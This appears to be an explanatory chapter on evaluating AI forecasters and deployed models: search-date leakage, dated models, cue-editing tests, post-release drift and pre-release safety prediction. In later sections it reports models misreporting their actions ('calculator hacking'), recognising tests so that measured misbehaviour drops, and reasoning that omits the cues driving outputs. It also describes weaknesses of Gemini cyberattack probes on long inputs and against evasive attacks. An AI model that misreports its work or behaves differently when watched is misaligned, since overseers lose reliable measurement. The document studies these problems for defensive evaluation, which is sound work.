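Many forecasting systems search the web before answering. To test them on past questions, researchers usually limit the search to pages from before a certain date. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with a limit of December 2018, and the results prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became widely known only after the COVID-19 pandemic began. Even if every page predates the limit, a modern search engine ranks those pages using what has become important since.

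*Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured how often searches with a date limit return later information. For 71% of 393 questions, Google returned at least one page with a major clue from after the date limit, and for 41% it returned a page that gave the answer. The figures for DuckDuckGo were 81% and 55%. Some sites had updated a page without changing its date. Others had added links to recent news. For example, the sidebar of a 2016 article about North Korean missiles mentioned a launch in December 2023.

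El Lahib and colleagues then gave the same model different sets of pages for 93 questions from after its training cutoff. Its mean squared error was 0.244 with no pages, 0.242 with pages free of later information and 0.108 with pages that contained strong clues, so almost all of the improvement came from leaked information. These 93 questions exaggerate the typical effect, because the researchers chose only questions for which Google had returned the answer. Still, the experiment shows that testing a model on events after its cutoff isn't enough to rule out leaks if the model can search the web.

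### Comparing the remedies

The easiest remedy is to tell the model to ignore everything after a certain date. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) tested this with nine models and about 470 questions. Without the instruction, the models were much more accurate on questions that resolved before their cutoffs than on later ones. Telling them to use only knowledge from before January 2023 closed 48% of this gap.

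The later questions might have been harder, so Li and colleagues also compared two models on the same questions from late 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training text covered that period, had a mean squared error of 0.136, compared with 0.204 for GPT-5.1, whose training text ended earlier. On questions that neither could have seen, GPT-5.1 was slightly better. Some of DeepSeek's advantage may have come from recent background information rather than the outcomes, but the instruction should have prevented it from using either.

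A better remedy is to use only questions that resolve after the training cutoff, but developers' stated cutoffs aren't guaranteed to be accurate. A version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 answered that it had no record of a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi that year. When Paleka and colleagues added a line giving its cutoff as November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. This may have been a guess, since press reports in October had discussed a possible visit, but Paleka and colleagues recommend leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff. The model's release date is a safer limit, provided nobody later adds information to its instructions.

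This remedy leaves few questions for the newest models, all from one short era, so it can measure how well a model forecasts now but not whether its accuracy is stable. Live benchmarks such as ForecastBench, which collect forecasts before the outcomes exist, eventually cover many eras, but that takes a long time, and companies may replace the model before enough outcomes arrive. A live test can also overstate the forecasting ability of a model that has merely copied human forecasts from the web.

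Researchers who want to test across many periods without waiting can use models trained only on text up to a given date. *DatedGPT* (Yan, Tang and colleagues, 2026) trained twelve small models from scratch, with yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. Each model rated the following year's company news as good, bad or neutral for the share price. A trading strategy based on these ratings had a Sharpe ratio of 3.20, compared with 3.65 when the ratings came from the 2024 model, which had seen later text. If the two versions are otherwise equally good, leakage from later text accounts for about an eighth of the higher figure.

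These models are far too weak to stand in for leading ones. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge on which guessing scores 25%, the DatedGPT models scored 23% to 24%. Other small models did little better, so the DatedGPT models are limited mainly by their size rather than their cutoffs. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) therefore describes the accuracy of its own dated models as a conservative lower bound.

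Dated models are also useful as a baseline for memory. *Reading or Remembering?* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) gave models only a date and asked whether US economic growth in that quarter had been above 2%. Models that could not have seen the answers had an AUC of up to 0.64, instead of the 0.5 expected from guessing, because their tendency to answer one way happened to match the periods when growth was strong. Comparing a modern model's AUC with 0.5 would therefore overestimate its memory. Six of seven modern models still did significantly better than a set of dated models on the same questions.

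Arunkumar and colleagues then tested whether this memory improved growth forecasts based on the US central bank's statements. The estimated improvements were a few percent of the root mean squared error, but with 50 quarters of data, an improvement had to be at least 8.8% to 13.1% for the test to detect it reliably. Asking about the outcomes directly was a much more sensitive test of memory than comparing forecasts.

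| Remedy | Advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to ignore later events | Works with any past data | Left 52% of the gap in accuracy |
| Questions from after the cutoff | Suits new models | Few questions, all from one short era |
| Live forecasts | The outcomes don't exist yet | Slow |
| Models trained up to a given date | Cover many eras at once | Much weaker than leading models |

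### Changing one cue in a text

Instead of shuffling a column, an analyst can change one cue in the text, keep everything else the same and compare the outputs. The extra line about GPT-4o's cutoff was a test of this kind, and El Lahib and colleagues did the same when they swapped one set of web pages for another.

Suppose a phone company uses a language model to estimate from a customer's email how likely the customer is to leave. The company wants to know how much the model relies on mentions of a competitor. It takes four emails that mention one, replaces the sentence containing the mention with a neutral sentence of similar length, and runs the model on both versions. The gain in the last column is the squared error without the mention minus the squared error with it.

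| Email | Forecast with the mention | Forecast without it | Customer left? | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 50% | Yes | 0.21 |
| 2 | 70% | 30% | No | −0.40 |
| 3 | 60% | 30% | No | −0.27 |
| 4 | 90% | 60% | Yes | 0.15 |

Mentioning a competitor raises the forecast by 32.5 percentage points on average, so the model relies on it heavily. But the average gain is −0.08, so the mention made the forecasts for these emails worse on average. Four emails are too few to judge whether the mention is a useful predictor.

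This comparison covers only emails that contain the cue. To measure the overall gain defined earlier, the company would also add a mention to emails without one. The forecast that ignores the cue is then the average of the forecasts for the two versions, weighted by how common mentions are. If a fifth of all emails mention a competitor, that forecast for the first email is 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 50% = 56%.

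A language model can give different answers to the same request, so the company should run each version several times. If a single forecast varies with a standard deviation of 10 points, the difference between two averages of ten runs has a standard error of about 4.5 points. Any change in wording may also affect the output, so the company should edit an irrelevant sentence as a control. If that edit moves the forecast by 20 points, the effect of the competitor's name is weaker evidence that the model relies on the name.

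Correlated cues cause the same problem in text that income and rent caused for the retailer. A customer who mentions a competitor may also ask how to keep their phone number, so the company should also try removing both cues together. It should read the edited emails, because a careless edit can create an email no customer would write, such as a reply to an offer that the email no longer mentions.

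### Why the model's stated reasons are insufficient evidence

A model's explanation of its forecast is also model output, and it may omit cues that changed the forecast. Asking for an explanation therefore can't reliably replace removing cues and comparing the forecasts, though it would be much easier. In the example, the model might attribute all four forecasts to the customer's complaints about price, even though removing the competitor's name lowers each one by 30 points or more.

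Li and colleagues' experiment provides evidence of this. They checked whether the models' written reasoning referred to events after January 2023, the limit they had set. No such reference appeared in 98.8% of the texts from models trained to reason at length, compared with 98.2% for the other models. Yet the reasoning models had a larger gap in squared error between questions from before and after the cutoffs, at 0.097 against 0.067. Someone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the instruction had worked almost perfectly.

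The model's stated reasons are still useful for finding cues to test. If they often include a customer's late payments, the company can edit the late payments and see whether the forecast changes. It should also test cues that never appear in the stated reasons.

### Treating each change after release as an era boundary

The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) points out that a test without leakage can still differ greatly from actual use. After release, a language model's surroundings change often, sometimes without its operator being told. The operator should record the date of every known change and treat each date as the start of a new era.

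| What changes | How to isolate its effect |
|---|---|
| Model version | Run both versions on the same test set |
| Instructions | Run the same version with the old and new instructions |
| Tools | Replay saved tool responses, then repeat the test with the new tools |
| Users and their requests | Run the same version on samples of old and new requests |
| Retrieved documents | Repeat the same requests with the old and new documents |

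A fixed test set makes a change much easier to detect because both versions face the same cases. Suppose the old version gets 80 of 1,000 cases wrong and the new one gets 110 wrong. If these were separate samples, the difference would be about 2.3 standard errors. With the same cases, the operator might see that the new version failed on 40 that the old one got right and succeeded on 10 that the old one got wrong. If nothing had changed, these 50 cases would split about evenly. The difference of 30 is 30/√50, or about 4.2 standard errors.

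The operator must also keep the scoring fixed. Many teams use a second language model to grade answers, and an update to the grader can look like a change in the model being tested, just as METR's corrections affected its trend. Fixed test sets also become outdated. Their questions may enter the next model's training text, correct answers may change, and users may start making requests that the set doesn't include. The operator should keep the old set for comparing versions and regularly add recent requests as a separate sample.

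Large changes can also occur between known release dates. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, examined about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four OpenAI releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For the typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more within a release than between consecutive releases. OpenAI had updated the model's instructions between release dates, which may explain some of this variation. An operator who recorded only the model's version would have missed those updates.

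Agents are harder to test on fixed cases because their tools' responses are part of the input. If someone has edited a file since the last test, an agent that reads it may behave differently even if the agent hasn't changed. Replaying saved tool responses avoids this problem only while the new version of the agent uses its tools as the old one did. Williams and colleagues used another language model to simulate the missing responses for OpenAI's coding agent. When they also gave that model the original conversation, the code as it was at the time, past tool responses and read-only network access, a GPT-5.4 judge could hardly tell simulated runs from real ones. It mistook the simulated run for the real one 49.5% of the time, compared with 11.6% without these additions.

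### A classifier that failed on long inputs

Some companies monitor their language models with probes, small classifiers that read the numbers a model computes internally while it processes text. Probes need little extra computation because the model computes these numbers anyway. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind developed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks.

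The researchers trained most of the probes only on short inputs, then tested them on inputs of up to about a million tokens (words or parts of words). The long inputs were synthetic. The researchers made harmless ones by combining real coding requests with large amounts of published code, and harmful ones by inserting attack requests into such code. The results are therefore evidence about a change that occurs in real use, but they don't measure the probes' accuracy in live use.

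| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score of all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Weighted average (attention) | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Highest token scores | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Highest average in a ten-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention, trained on long inputs too | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

Averaging token scores fails because a long harmless text dilutes a short harmful one. Suppose harmless tokens score −1, the 100 tokens of an attack score +5, and the probe flags any average above zero. If the text also contains 100 harmless tokens, the average is 2 and the probe flags it. With 900,000, the average falls to almost −1 and the probe misses the attack.

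Scoring a text by its highest-scoring token keeps harmless tokens from diluting the score, but each extra token adds another chance of a false alarm. If each harmless token has a one in a million chance of crossing the threshold, independently of the others, a text of 200 tokens has a 0.02% chance of a false alarm and one of 900,000 tokens has a 59% chance. Averaging over ten tokens at a time and then taking the highest average was a good compromise. Training on long inputs worked about as well but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

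A move to longer texts is an input shift, since the same request is just as harmful in a long text as in a short one. But the relationship between the average score and harm has changed, because a low average no longer indicates a harmless text. As with the satellite images, the kind of shift depends on how the analyst represents the inputs.

An operator could easily overlook such a failure. If one long input in 10,000 is an attack, missing every attack adds only 0.01 percentage points to the overall error rate, and the attention probe's lack of false alarms would look like a strength. The operator can insert known attacks of different lengths into the monitored traffic and track the share the probe detects. None of the methods reliably caught attacks designed to avoid detection.

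### Pre-release tests as predictors

Before releasing a model, developers test how often it misbehaves. The test result is a predictor, and the rate of misbehaviour in use is the outcome. This relationship can also stop holding, so developers should record their forecasts of that rate before release and compare them with the rate observed afterwards.

Williams and colleagues tested a method for predicting how the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour would change in a new model. They took conversations from an earlier model, deleted its last answer and had the new model write a replacement. A fixed grader then measured the rate of misbehaviour in the new answers. They compared this method with OpenAI's existing tests, which use difficult requests that had caused misbehaviour before. Among the kinds of misbehaviour that both methods covered and whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the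 new method predicted the direction of the change correctly 92% of the time. The existing tests did so 54% of the time, which is close to chance.

The new method did less well at predicting the rates themselves. Its predictions correlated at 0.91 with the actual rates on a logarithmic scale, but probably largely because some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others. A better benchmark is to assume that each rate will stay the same as for the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the new method beat this benchmark for 11 of the 20 kinds and was no better overall. It beat the benchmark for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but a developer can't know in advance which kinds those will be.

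The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find the cause of the errors, Williams and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own release. The conversations then no longer differed, so any remaining error came from differences between the test environment and the live service. These differences caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect test environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

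Simulations can also miss rare failures. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of a million has about a 10% chance of including it. Conversations with an old model also may not show what happens when a new one gets new tools. After release, developers also have to wait for outcomes, and they need sequential tests if they check the rates repeatedly.

A test can also mislead because the model may recognize it. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 records of its own behaviour and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the records from each group of traditional tests as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. Being able to recognize a test doesn't prove that a model behaves differently in one. However, in tests for deception and similar misbehaviour, the model's written reasoning mentioned being tested in 1.2% to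 26.8% of cases, compared with 0.018% in real use. Every measure of test awareness for the simulated conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of its value for real ones.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the cases it doesn't recognize as tests and in 2% of the cases it does. If it recognizes 20% of the test cases, the measured rate is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 2% = 8.4%. If the next version recognizes 90% of them and is otherwise the same, the measured rate falls to 2.8%. The developer would think misbehaviour had fallen by two-thirds, while users would still encounter it 10% of the time. To detect this, the developer can change only the cues that identify a test, such as an exam-like format, and see whether the rate of misbehaviour rises.
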